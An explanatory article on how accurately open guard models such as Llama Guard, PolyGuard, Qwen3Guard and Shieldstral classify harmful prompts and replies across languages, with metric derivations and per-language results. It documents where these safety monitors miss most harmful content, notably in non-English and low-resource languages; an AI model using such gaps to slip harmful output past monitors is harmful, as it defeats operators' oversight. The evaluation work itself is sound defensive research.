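# Accuracy of open guard models by language: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and their successors

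## What guard models do and how their accuracy in a language is measured

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or harmful. It runs separately from the chatbot, so an operator can block a flagged message, log it or send it to a person without retraining the chatbot. Meta released an early and influential one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Google, Alibaba, NVIDIA and several smaller groups have since released their own. All of these models are open, so anyone can download the weights and test them.

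Developers train guard models mostly on text in English and a few other widely written languages. Low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, often enter the training data only through machine translation, as *BanglaShield* (2026) notes in presenting a guard model for Bengali. A request that a guard model flags in English may therefore pass in Bengali or Swahili. It is hard to determine how often this happens because developers and independent testers publish different metrics on different test sets.

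### What goes in and what comes out

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the input for Llama Guard 4. The input begins with an instruction to check the messages of one role, User or Agent, for unsafe content. It then lists the forbidden categories, from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of code interpreters, followed by the conversation. It ends with instructions to assess only the last message and to answer in a set format. In Meta's sample conversation, a user asks for the colour of an apple and then for the colour of the sky, and the chatbot answers that the sky is blue. The guard model returns "safe". If a message breaks the rules, the model returns "unsafe" and, on a second line, the codes of the violated categories.

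The sample is a case of response classification, which means judging the chatbot's reply, usually together with the prompt. Prompt classification means judging the user's message alone. Meta's format requires the input to omit the reply when the guard model classifies a prompt, and to include both messages when it classifies a reply, since the question gives the answer its context. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, drew this distinction because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it. In their example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the chatbot's recommendation to steal one from a zoo is not. One model handles both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

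NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, reproduces Meta's advice that filtering prompts stops unsafe content before the chatbot writes anything, while filtering responses gives the chatbot a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering responses did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. The chatbot may still respond safely to a harmful prompt that the guard model misses. A guard model's score on prompts also doesn't measure how well it classifies responses. Some guard models classify only one of the two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, presents a classifier for prompts only.

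Outputs differ too. PolyGuard, a multilingual family from 2025, adds a label for whether the chatbot refused the request, as *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety study of Arabic language models, describes. Google's ShieldGemma takes one policy at a time and answers Yes or No to the question whether the text violates it. *ShieldGemma* (2024) turns that answer into a probability. With the settings that Google used for its published scores, the calculation is simply

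$$\text{probability of harm} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

and the highest probability across the policies becomes the overall score. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Google reports "optimal F1", the F1 at the most favourable threshold. An operator who sets one threshold on English data and then applies it to Thai may not get the most favourable result in Thai.

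Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Strict mode counts these texts as harmful, and loose mode counts them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives its 8-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English sets of prompts, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each set. Using either mode for all seven sets gives an average of about 86. The four-point gap is as large as some differences between languages, so it matters which mode, or mix of modes, produced a score.

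### Recall, precision and F1

In this invented example, people have labelled 1,000 prompts, 400 as harmful and 600 as safe, and a guard model then sorts them as follows.

| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Safe prompts | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Harmful-prompt recall is the share of truly harmful prompts that the model flags: 320 of 400, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the model wrongly flags: 60 of 600, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, here 320 of 380, or 0.84. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the harmful class, which comes to 0.82. (*HaloGuard 1.0* also gives the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall.)

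For someone who runs a chatbot, recall and the false positive rate are the useful pair. Recall tells how much gets through, and the false positive rate how many ordinary users the guard model obstructs. Most studies of guard models nevertheless publish F1 alone. The two can be connected. Let $p$ be the share of harmful items in the test set, $R$ the recall and $FPR$ the false positive rate. Out of all items, the model correctly flags a share $pR$, misses $p(1-R)$ and wrongly flags $(1-p)FPR$. F1 equals twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus both kinds of error, so

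$$F1 = \frac{2pR}{pR + p + (1-p)\,FPR}$$

With the invented counts this is 0.64 / (0.32 + 0.40 + 0.06), again 0.82.

The problem is that F1 depends on $p$, which describes the test set and not the model. A useless model that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so the formula simplifies to $F1 = 2p/(1+p)$. The table compares that model with the invented one, which has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in every row.

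| Harmful share of the test set | F1 of the invented model | F1 of a model that flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 78% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.95 |

On a test set that is nine-tenths harmful, the model that flags everything scores highest. The 78% row comes from a real Polish test set, which Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built in *PL-Guard*. It has 900 items, with 50 for each hazard category and 200 safe ones, so seven in nine are harmful. The paper avoids the worst of the problem by reporting macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the safe class. A model that flags everything has an F1 of zero on the safe class, so its macro F1 on this test is only about 0.44. One baseline, the small commercial model GPT-4.1-nano with one example per hazard in its instructions, scored 0.437. That is almost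 exactly what a model that flags everything would score, though the score alone can't prove that GPT-4.1-nano did so.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between languages. If an English test set is 10% harmful and a Thai one is 78% harmful, a guard model that behaves identically in both languages will score 28 F1 points higher in Thai. Testers can rule this out by translating one test set into every language and keeping its labels. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 17 languages. Test sets that speakers of each language write separately are closer to real use, but their F1 scores are comparable only if the sets have the same share of harmful examples.

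Some test sets contain nothing but harmful prompts. There $p$ is 1, false positives cannot occur, and F1 reduces to $2R/(1+R)$. Recall then follows from F1:

$$R = \frac{F1}{2 - F1}$$

An F1 of 0.80 on such a set means that the model caught 67% of the harmful prompts, and an F1 of 0.60 means that it caught 43%. F1 is higher than recall here unless recall is perfect or zero. The same formula gives the minimum recall on a mixed test set. Any false positives lower F1, so recall must be at least $F1/(2-F1)$, whatever the share of harmful prompts. For the invented model, with an F1 of 0.82, that minimum is about 0.70, and its actual recall is 0.80.

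The conversion is exact only if every prompt in the test set is labeled harmful, and relabeling a test set may change that. MultiJail consists of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages, but Kumar and colleagues scored guard models on it against two new sets of safety labels, named after Llama Guard and the guard model Aegis. If some prompts are labeled safe in either set, the conversion gives only the lower limit.

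Inan and colleagues mainly use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a model's performance across all possible thresholds. They use precision, recall and F1 only for comparisons with Microsoft's Azure moderation service and GPT-4, because neither gave them probability scores. An area of 0.85 is not equivalent to an F1 of 0.85, and no formula converts one into the other.

### Language gap and retention

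The language gap is a guard model's English score minus its score in another language on the same test and metric. Retention is the score in the other language divided by the English score.

Suppose the invented guard model now receives the same 1,000 prompts in translation and flags 224 of the 400 harmful ones and 12 of the 600 safe ones. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.56, a gap of 24 points and a retention of 70%, while F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.70, a gap of 12 points and a retention of 86%. F1 falls less because the model also flags fewer safe prompts, which partly offsets the harmful ones it misses. Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4's classification of replies show the same pattern, with F1 falling by 10 points from English to the average of seven other languages while recall falls by 26. The gap in F1 is therefore a poor measure of the gap in recall when the false positive rate also changes.

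Neither the gap nor retention means much without the English score. A gap of 10 points is a ninth of the English score for a model that scores 0.90, and a third for one that scores 0.30. Retention corrects for this, but it favors models that were weak to begin with. On RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text, Kumar and colleagues measured an F1 of 48.5 in English and 44.9 in the other languages for Llama Guard 3, a gap of under 4 points and a retention of 92%. DuoGuard, a small multilingual guard model, scored 91.8 and 50.5, a gap of 41 points and a retention of 55%. Llama Guard 3 ranks first by either measure, although DuoGuard has the higher F1 both in English and in the other languages. The extreme case is again the model that flags everything, which has no gap and 100% retention in every language.

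### Resource tiers

Studies that cover dozens of languages usually sort them into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, according to how much text in each language is available for training, and report an average for each group.

One way to sort languages is by their share of web text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for large language models. Languages with more than 1% of the archive, such as Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, are high-resource. Those with 0.1% to 1%, such as Arabic, Korean and Thai, are medium-resource, and those with less than 0.1%, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, are low-resource. The number of speakers isn't considered, so Bengali is low-resource despite having 285 million native speakers by the paper's count.

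Other researchers use a published scheme, such as the one Joshi and colleagues drew up in 2020, which sorts languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. A language can have plenty of raw web text but little labelled data, so the two methods can disagree.

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) uses "high-resource" and "low-resource" more loosely. It presents a guard model for 100 languages, trained on 13 that it calls high-resource, including Swahili, Tamil and Filipino. Its low-resource test group includes Thai, Icelandic and Slovenian. Deng and colleagues class Swahili as low-resource and Thai as medium-resource. The difference is probably due partly to how Bansal and Mishra chose their training languages. They grouped the 100 languages by how similarly a multilingual language model represents them and took one or two from each group, which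 meant taking Swahili from one of them. Averages for "low-resource languages" can't be compared across studies without checking which languages each one includes.

Another difficulty is that guard models do not learn safety from web text. Korean makes up 9.9% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than German, French and Spanish combined, which a tier based on CommonCrawl would not show. Where a developer publishes its training mix, that mix may predict the model's accuracy in a language better than the tier does.

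### The main models and their languages

Here, a supported language is one that the developer says the model was trained or tested for. A supported language may have had little training data or no testing. Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, but about 95% of the training data is in 13 of them. DuoGuard supports 29 languages by Bansal and Mishra's count, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its developers evaluated it on four. *IndicGuard* (2026) names the ten Indian languages in its training data and tests six more, including Dogri and Sanskrit, separately as unseen languages. For *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, the table gives the number of languages that the developers chose for the multilingual part of the training data.

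The English-only entries come from the developers' own statements. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the first Llama Guard entirely on English and gave no guarantee for other languages, and Google's *Model Page* describes ShieldGemma as available in English. ShieldGemma 2 classifies images, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, so ShieldGemma has no multilingual successor for text. Llama Guard 4 covers the same languages as Llama Guard 3 for text, according to the description on DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* page lists nine languages for the model.

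Sizes are in billions of parameters. Bansal and Mishra list the Qwen version of PolyGuard at 2.5 billion, but Kumar and colleagues built it on a 7-billion-parameter model from version 2.5 of Qwen.

| Model | Developer | Released | Size | Supported languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | December 2023 | 7 | English |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | 7 | English |
| ShieldGemma | Google | July 2024 | 2, 9, 27 | English |
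| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | July 2024 (8B) | 1, 8, 11 | 8: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai |
| PolyGuard | Kumar and colleagues | April 2025 | 0.5, 7, 8 | 17: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish, Thai |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12 | The 8 of Llama Guard 3 for text; English for text with images |
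| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | undated | 8 | 9: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish, Thai |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba (Qwen Team) | October 2025 (report) | 0.6, 4, 8 | 119 languages and dialects |
| CREST | Bansal and Mishra, Repello AI | December 2025 | 0.28, 0.56 | 100, of which 13 in training |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba (AAIG) | January 2026 | 0.6, 8 | 25 |
| IndicGuard | L3Cube Pune | June 2026 | 4 | 11: English, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu |
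| HaloGuard 1.0 | Astroware AI | July 2026 | 0.8, 4 | 46, prompts only |

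## What developers report about their own models

The developer of a guard model usually publishes a model card, a short document on the model's training, uses and test results, and sometimes a technical report. These documents often don't show how well the model works in a particular language, such as Hindi. Meta published an F1 score for each supported language with Llama Guard 3 in 2024 but not with Llama Guard 4 a year later. Alibaba and the French company Mistral AI each report scores for ten languages and an average for the rest. PolyGuard's developers mostly publish averages, and the earliest models have scores only for English.

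### The English-only models

Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard from 13,997 English prompts and replies. Meta's red team (staff who normally attack a system to find its weaknesses) labelled the data by hand. The researchers trained the model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest, where the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies. The test data was all in English, so the test did not measure accuracy in other languages.

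WildGuard and ShieldGemma followed in mid-2024, and their developers also worked in English. WildGuard's own test set is English, and Kumar and colleagues argue that training mainly on English data limits how well such models work in other languages, even though the underlying language models can handle other languages. Google's paper on ShieldGemma uses two public English test sets, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. An operator can run either model on Thai text, but the developers' documents don't indicate how well it would work.

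### Llama Guard 3, language by language

For Llama Guard 3, Meta added conversations in other languages to the English training data, some from people and some from language models. It also collected harmless multilingual prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, to teach the guard model not to flag them. The model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, gives results on an internal test set built around the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The table compares these results with those for Llama Guard 2. The last column gives the lowest recall possible for each F1, calculated as $F1/(2-F1)$.

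| Language | Llama Guard 2: F1 | False positive rate | Llama Guard 3: F1 | False positive rate | Llama Guard 3: minimum recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.877 | 0.081 | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.911 | 0.012 | 0.943 | 0.036 | 0.89 |
| German | 0.795 | 0.062 | 0.877 | 0.032 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.876 | 0.001 | 0.875 | 0.023 | 0.78 |
| Italian | 0.681 | 0.039 | 0.873 | 0.038 | 0.77 |
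| Hindi | 0.832 | 0.062 | 0.871 | 0.050 | 0.77 |
| Portuguese | 0.845 | 0.032 | 0.860 | 0.060 | 0.75 |
| Thai | 0.822 | 0.078 | 0.834 | 0.030 | 0.72 |

Llama Guard 3's F1 score is 6 to 11 points lower in the other tested languages than in English, except in French, where it is slightly higher. Llama Guard 2 also did better in French than in English, so the French part of the test is probably easier. The model card does not give the number of examples in each language, and differences of a point or two may be noise.

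These scores are for replies, read together with the prompts. For prompts alone, Meta gives one English figure and one multilingual figure. It does publish precision, recall and the false positive rate with them, which few developers do, and from those three numbers the harmful share of the test set can be worked out. With precision $P$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $FPR$, the share is

$$p = \frac{P \cdot FPR}{P \cdot FPR + R(1-P)}$$

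| Llama Guard 3 on Meta's test | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0.947 | 55% |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.054 | 0.900 | 35% |
| English replies | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.040 | 0.939 | 43% |
| Multilingual replies | 0.929 | 0.805 | 0.033 | 0.862 | 35% |

The English sets contain more harmful text, which raises the English F1. If 35% of the English prompts were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of 0.92, and the gap on prompts would shrink from 5 points to 2. The gap on replies would shrink only from 8 points to 7. Recall, which doesn't depend on the harmful share, is 4 points lower outside English on prompts and 13 points lower on replies. On Meta's own test, Llama Guard 3 therefore has a modest language gap on prompts and a considerable one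 on replies.

The implied share also gives a rough estimate of recall for single languages. If 35% of the Thai replies are harmful, as in the multilingual set overall, an F1 of 0.834 and a false positive rate of 0.030 imply a recall of about 0.76. On the same assumption, French recall is about 0.95. Individual languages therefore probably vary widely around the multilingual average of 0.805.

#### Unsupported languages and smaller versions

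In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) tested the same 8-billion-parameter model in two languages that Meta doesn't list as supported. It reached an F1 of 0.890 in Vietnamese and 0.915 in Indonesian, higher than in six of the seven supported languages other than English. They left out the seventh, Thai, which is the model's weakest. So on Meta's internal data, official support is a poor guide to accuracy. Meta may have left the two languages off the list for other reasons, such as which languages its chatbots support.

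Their paper is mainly about shrinking Llama Guard 3 to run on a phone. The table averages their results over the eight non-English languages they tested.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | English F1 | Average F1, eight other languages | English false positive rate | Average false positive rate, eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.939 | 0.888 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1B | 0.899 | 0.854 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
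| 1B-INT4 (compressed) | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.084 | 0.109 |

The compressed version wrongly flags almost three times as many safe texts outside English as the 8B model does, and in German the rate rises from 3% to 14%. Fedorov and colleagues write that it matches or beats the ordinary 1B version on F1 in five of the eight languages, but their table shows only four, with a tie in Italian and higher scores in Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. It loses 3 to 4 points in Hindi and Indonesian and almost 7 in French. An English test alone would have missed these losses, because in English it gains half a point.

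Milder compression has a similar but much smaller effect. Meta also offers the 8B model with 8-bit weights, which make it about 40% smaller. The compressed model's recall on replies is 0.6 points lower in English and 2 points lower in the other languages.

### Llama Guard 3 in front of a chatbot

In use, a guard model has to catch whatever its chatbot produces, not just the kinds of examples collected in a test set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the chatbot models that Llama Guard 3 accompanies, includes an experiment closer to these conditions. Meta ran the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, with and without Llama Guard 3, and compared how often the chatbot broke the safety policy (the violation rate) and how often it refused harmless requests (the false refusal rate). The figures are relative changes, so a drop of 50% means half as many violations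 as without the guard model.

| Language | Violations, filtering prompts | Violations, filtering replies | Violations, filtering both | False refusals, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +102% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +27% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +29% |
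| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +29% |

A reply filter removes a violation when it flags the harmful reply, so the column for replies can be read as recall on the harmful replies that Llama 3 actually gave. On that reading, Llama Guard 3 caught three quarters of them in English and slightly under half on average in the other seven languages, far below the 0.931 and 0.805 on Meta's test set. A likely reason is that Llama 3 has its own safety training, so its remaining harmful replies are less obvious. With both filters on, 14% of the original violations remain in English and an average of 38% remain in the other languages.

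F1 on Meta's test set also does not predict which languages the filter protects best. French has the highest F1 in the model card, but filtering replies removes fewer violations in French than in German, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. Thai has the lowest F1, but Italian, which scores 4 points higher, gets the least protection.

False refusals roughly double in English and rise by 27% to 62% in the other languages. Some of the English advantage may therefore come from the model flagging more English requests overall, including harmless ones. Meta doesn't publish the starting rates, so readers can't check this. A rise in false refusals from 1% to 2% would bother few users, and a language that started with fewer violations may still have fewer after a smaller reduction. Meta breaks violations down by hazard category only for English, so the table doesn't show whether the guard model misses hate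 speech or weapons advice in Hindi.

### Llama Guard 4

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on April 30, 2025, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Meta trained it on the earlier versions' data and new multilingual text, some written by experts and some translated from English. The model card, available in full on Hugging Face, has two lines of results for text without images, one for English and one for the average of the seven other languages.

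| Llama Guard 4, filtering replies | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Average of seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |

According to Meta's figures, the model misses more than half of the harmful replies outside English. It also flags few safe replies there, so it is much more permissive than in English. An operator who can adjust the threshold might catch more of the harmful replies by lowering it for non-English text, but this would also produce more false positives. Meta gives no figures for prompts and doesn't break down the results for the seven languages, so recall in Thai or Hindi could be well below 43% without the card showing it.

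The card also says that, on the same test, recall was 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's in English and 2 points lower in the other languages. This implies a recall for Llama Guard 3 of 65% in English and 45% in the other languages, but Llama Guard 3's own card gives 93% and 81% for the same task. Meta ran both tests on internal data. The newer test weights all hazard categories equally, but the tests may differ in other ways too.

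In both of Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3's recall is lower outside English, by 13 points in one and 20 in the other. The size of the gap depends on the test as well as the model.

### Models built for many languages

DuoGuard and PolyGuard both appeared in early 2025 as multilingual models. DuoGuard's developers evaluated it on four languages, all of which, Kumar and colleagues point out, have very large amounts of text available. DuoGuard also takes a single piece of text as input, so checking a reply in context requires pasting the prompt and reply together, and the model may not handle the combined text well.

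PolyGuard covers 17 languages. Of its 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuard's English data, and most of the rest are real conversations between people and chatbots. On the developers' own test set, the 7-billion-parameter version built on Qwen has an F1 of 87.1 for prompts and 74.1 for replies, each a single figure for all 17 languages. On four other collections they separate English from an average of the remaining languages:

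| Test set | PolyGuard F1 in English | PolyGuard F1 in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation, translated | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| MultiJail, Llama Guard labels | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| XSafety, Llama Guard labels | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The gap is 5 to 8 points on three of the sets and 37 points on XSafety, a multilingual collection of safety prompts. Nearly every other model Kumar and colleagues tested on XSafety also lost about half or more of its English score. Part of the drop is probably due to the set itself, perhaps its labels.

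The main results include scores for a few individual languages, each measured on a different collection of toxic text. PolyGuard's recall was 85% on an English collection, 84% on a Portuguese one, 65% on a Ukrainian one and 46% on Thai tweets. Its 17 supported languages include Thai but not Ukrainian. The collections differ too much to rank the languages, but an average would have hidden the 46% recall in a supported language.

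PolyGuard's language list includes none of the low-resource languages that Deng and colleagues give as examples, such as Bengali and Swahili, so the developers' averages cannot be assumed to apply to such languages.

#### Qwen3Guard's 119 languages

Alibaba claims far wider coverage for Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also breaks down the training data by language, which is rare for guard models. The percentages are shares of all 1.19 million examples.

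| Language | Prompts | Replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.0% | 17.6% | 26.6% |
| English | 8.3% | 13.6% | 21.9% |
| Korean | 4.1% | 5.8% | 9.9% |
| Indonesian | 2.0% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Russian | 2.7% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Japanese | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| German | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| French | 1.5% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Spanish | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Portuguese | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
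| Italian | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Thai | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| All others | 3.1% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 5.64% as the total for all other languages. This seems to be a misprint, since its figures for prompts and replies add up to 4.64%, and the column adds up to 100% only with the lower number. At 4.64%, the other languages have about 55,000 examples, or roughly 500 for each of the 106 languages if spread evenly.

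The real distribution is almost certainly less even. Because multilingual safety data is scarce, the Qwen team used its own translation model to translate its original examples into "15 additional languages". It doesn't list the 15, and some of them must be among the 13 in the table if the originals were mostly Chinese and English. Even if none of the 15 were among the 13, the remaining 91 languages would have no translated examples. In most of its 119 languages, Qwen3Guard relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned from general text, and on safety judgments carrying over from Chinese and English.

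The Qwen team argues that its guard models generalise strongly across languages. On RTP-LX, this holds for the 8-billion-parameter model only in strict mode, which treats "controversial" texts as harmful. In that mode, the model has an F1 of 92.1 in English and an average of 83.9 in the 30 languages that the team groups as "Others". In loose mode, the scores are 74.8 and 43.9, so the gap grows from 8 points to 31.

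The amount of training data also doesn't predict the scores of the named languages very well. Indonesian has the fourth-largest share of the data but the lowest F1 of the ten, 75.3 in strict mode. French has just over half as much data and scores 90.8. PolyGuard, whose developers don't list Indonesian among its languages, scores 74.6 on the same Indonesian prompts, which suggests that the Indonesian part of RTP-LX is hard or unusually labelled.

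OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers two open models that classify text by a policy the operator writes. It reports their performance in 14 languages, measured with a translated general-knowledge exam that the models answer as chatbots. OpenAI notes that this does not directly assess how they classify content under a policy.

### Shieldstral

In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced an open guard model with 3 billion parameters for text and images. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model returns a probability. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the 54.1 million training examples by type and source but not by language. The paper reports F1 scores for ten languages, separately for prompts and replies, on RTP-LX and PolyGuard's test set combined.

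| Language | Shieldstral F1, prompts | Shieldstral F1, replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 88.4 |
| Spanish | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Italian | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| French | 85.6 | 87.7 |
| Russian | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| Chinese | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Japanese | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| Korean | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| Arabic | 77.9 | 87.1 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 94.1 |
| Others | 68.7 | 88.5 |

Calvi and colleagues acknowledge that Shieldstral does worse on prompts in Arabic, Indonesian and other low-resource languages. Their table supports this, and two larger models in it beat Shieldstral by more than 13 points on the "Others" prompts. Developers don't always publish results like this. "Others" must also include German, Dutch and Polish, because they are in PolyGuard's test set but have no row of their own. Shieldstral's average for the low-resource languages alone may therefore be lower than its 68.7 for the whole group.

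The model appears to have almost no gap between languages on replies, and it scores highest in Indonesian. The test sets explain this better than the model does. PolyGuard's set contains no Indonesian, so the Indonesian score must come from RTP-LX alone, while the English score comes from both sets. Eight of the ten models that Calvi and colleagues tested score higher on Indonesian replies than on English ones, including ShieldGemma, which scores 22 points higher.

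The same mismatch affects the Indonesian score for prompts, but a minimum gap can be calculated there. Shieldstral's English score of 91.4 appears to be the plain average of its scores on RTP-LX and the English originals of PolyGuard's prompts. Calvi and colleagues also give WildGuard 91.4 in English, which is exactly the average of its scores on those sets in the Qwen team's tests (93.9 on RTP-LX and 88.9 on PolyGuard's prompts). If Shieldstral's 91.4 is the same kind of average, it must have scored at least 82.8 on the English part of RTP-LX, because no score can exceed 100. Its gap between English and Indonesian prompts on RTP-LX is then at least 27 points.

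### What a developer's own test can show

A guard model learns one policy, a set of rules on what counts as harmful, and its developer normally tests it by the same rules. Such a test can show how well the model applies that policy. It can also show how much accuracy under that policy falls from English to Hindi, if the two test sets have similar content and similar shares of harmful examples. Meta's English and Hindi test sets for Llama Guard 3 had different shares of harmful examples, and correcting for this required the published precision and false positive rates.

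A comparison between developers' models depends partly on whose test data is used. In Inan and colleagues' first results, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each did better on their own company's data. On Meta's test set of prompts, Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945, against 0.764 for the service. On OpenAI's set, the service led by 0.856 to 0.847. Both scored lower on ToxicChat, whose labels follow neither company's rules, with 0.626 for Llama Guard and 0.588 for the service. Meta says it left competitors out of the card for Llama Guard 4 because they usually follow a different policy, which would make a direct comparison misleading.

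Differences in policy can also look like differences in how well guard models handle a language. The Qwen team's Chinese test includes the team's own set of prompts on politically sensitive topics, which Qwen3Guard's policy treats as a category of harm. On that set, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, while other developers' models range from 5.7 to 48.3. Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by 17 points across all three sets of Chinese prompts, but by only 5 without the political set. Most of its lead therefore comes from sharing the test's definition of harm, rather than from handling Chinese better.

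The Qwen team found that test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label replies. It suspects that some test creators would let a borderline prompt through and trust the chatbot to answer it safely, while others would block it. If so, a model's score for classifying prompts on one developer's test is an especially poor guide to its score on another's.

Rival developers can report different scores for the same model even when they use the same test set. The Qwen team gives ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version an F1 of 75.8 on the English part of RTP-LX and 54.2 on the English prompts that PolyGuard's test set is based on, an average of 65. Calvi and colleagues report 52.0 for the same model on what appears to be the same pair of sets. They flagged a text when ShieldGemma's probability of harm passed 0.5, and a lower threshold in the Qwen team's test would explain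 the difference. This 13-point difference is larger than Llama Guard 3's drop from English to Thai on Meta's test.

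## Independent comparisons on harmful prompts translated into 17 languages

Guard models from different developers can be compared on PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that Kumar and colleagues released with PolyGuard. It contains the same conversations, with the same labels, in 17 languages, so F1 scores are also comparable across languages. Several other teams have since tested guard models on it. *YuFeng-XGuard*, by Alibaba's AAIG team, reports the most detailed results by language, covering 13 models, two of them the team's own.

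### How Kumar and colleagues built the test

The conversations come from the test portion of WildGuardMix, the English collection behind WildGuard. Each consists of one user prompt and one chatbot reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated them into 16 languages by writing a draft, checking it for errors, and revising it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for replies, reports that the resulting set has 29,053 replies from 1,709 conversations.

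Kumar and colleagues labelled the English originals and copied each label to all the translations. To label the originals, they combined WildGuardMix's existing labels with verdicts from Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o, and used Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model to settle disagreements. They labelled the training data in the same way, and there the Llama 3.1 model tended to flag content as harmful. If it did so in the test data too, the test favours stricter guard models.

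#### The human check

Copying a label from an original text to its translation works only if the translation is as harmful as the original. To check this, Kumar and colleagues sampled 50 texts in each of the 16 languages and gave each text to three raters who knew English and the target language. The raters scored the translation from 0 to 100 and labelled both versions as harmful or safe. Translation scores averaged 81, ranging from 76 in Japanese to 85 in Hindi.

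The raters often disagreed about harm. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They report an average of 0.46, but the values in their table average 0.41. If raters call about half of the texts harmful, these values mean two raters disagree on 27% to 30% of all texts. Agreement was about the same for the English originals as for the translations, so the raters disagreed mostly because they had different views of what counts as harmful, not because of translation quality.

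Agreement between the majority labels for the original and its translation was much higher, with an alpha of 0.94, which corresponds to a changed label for roughly 3% of the texts. Japanese is the exception, with an alpha of 0.76, or about six changed labels out of 50. However, the same raters judged both versions and may have repeated their first answer for the second.

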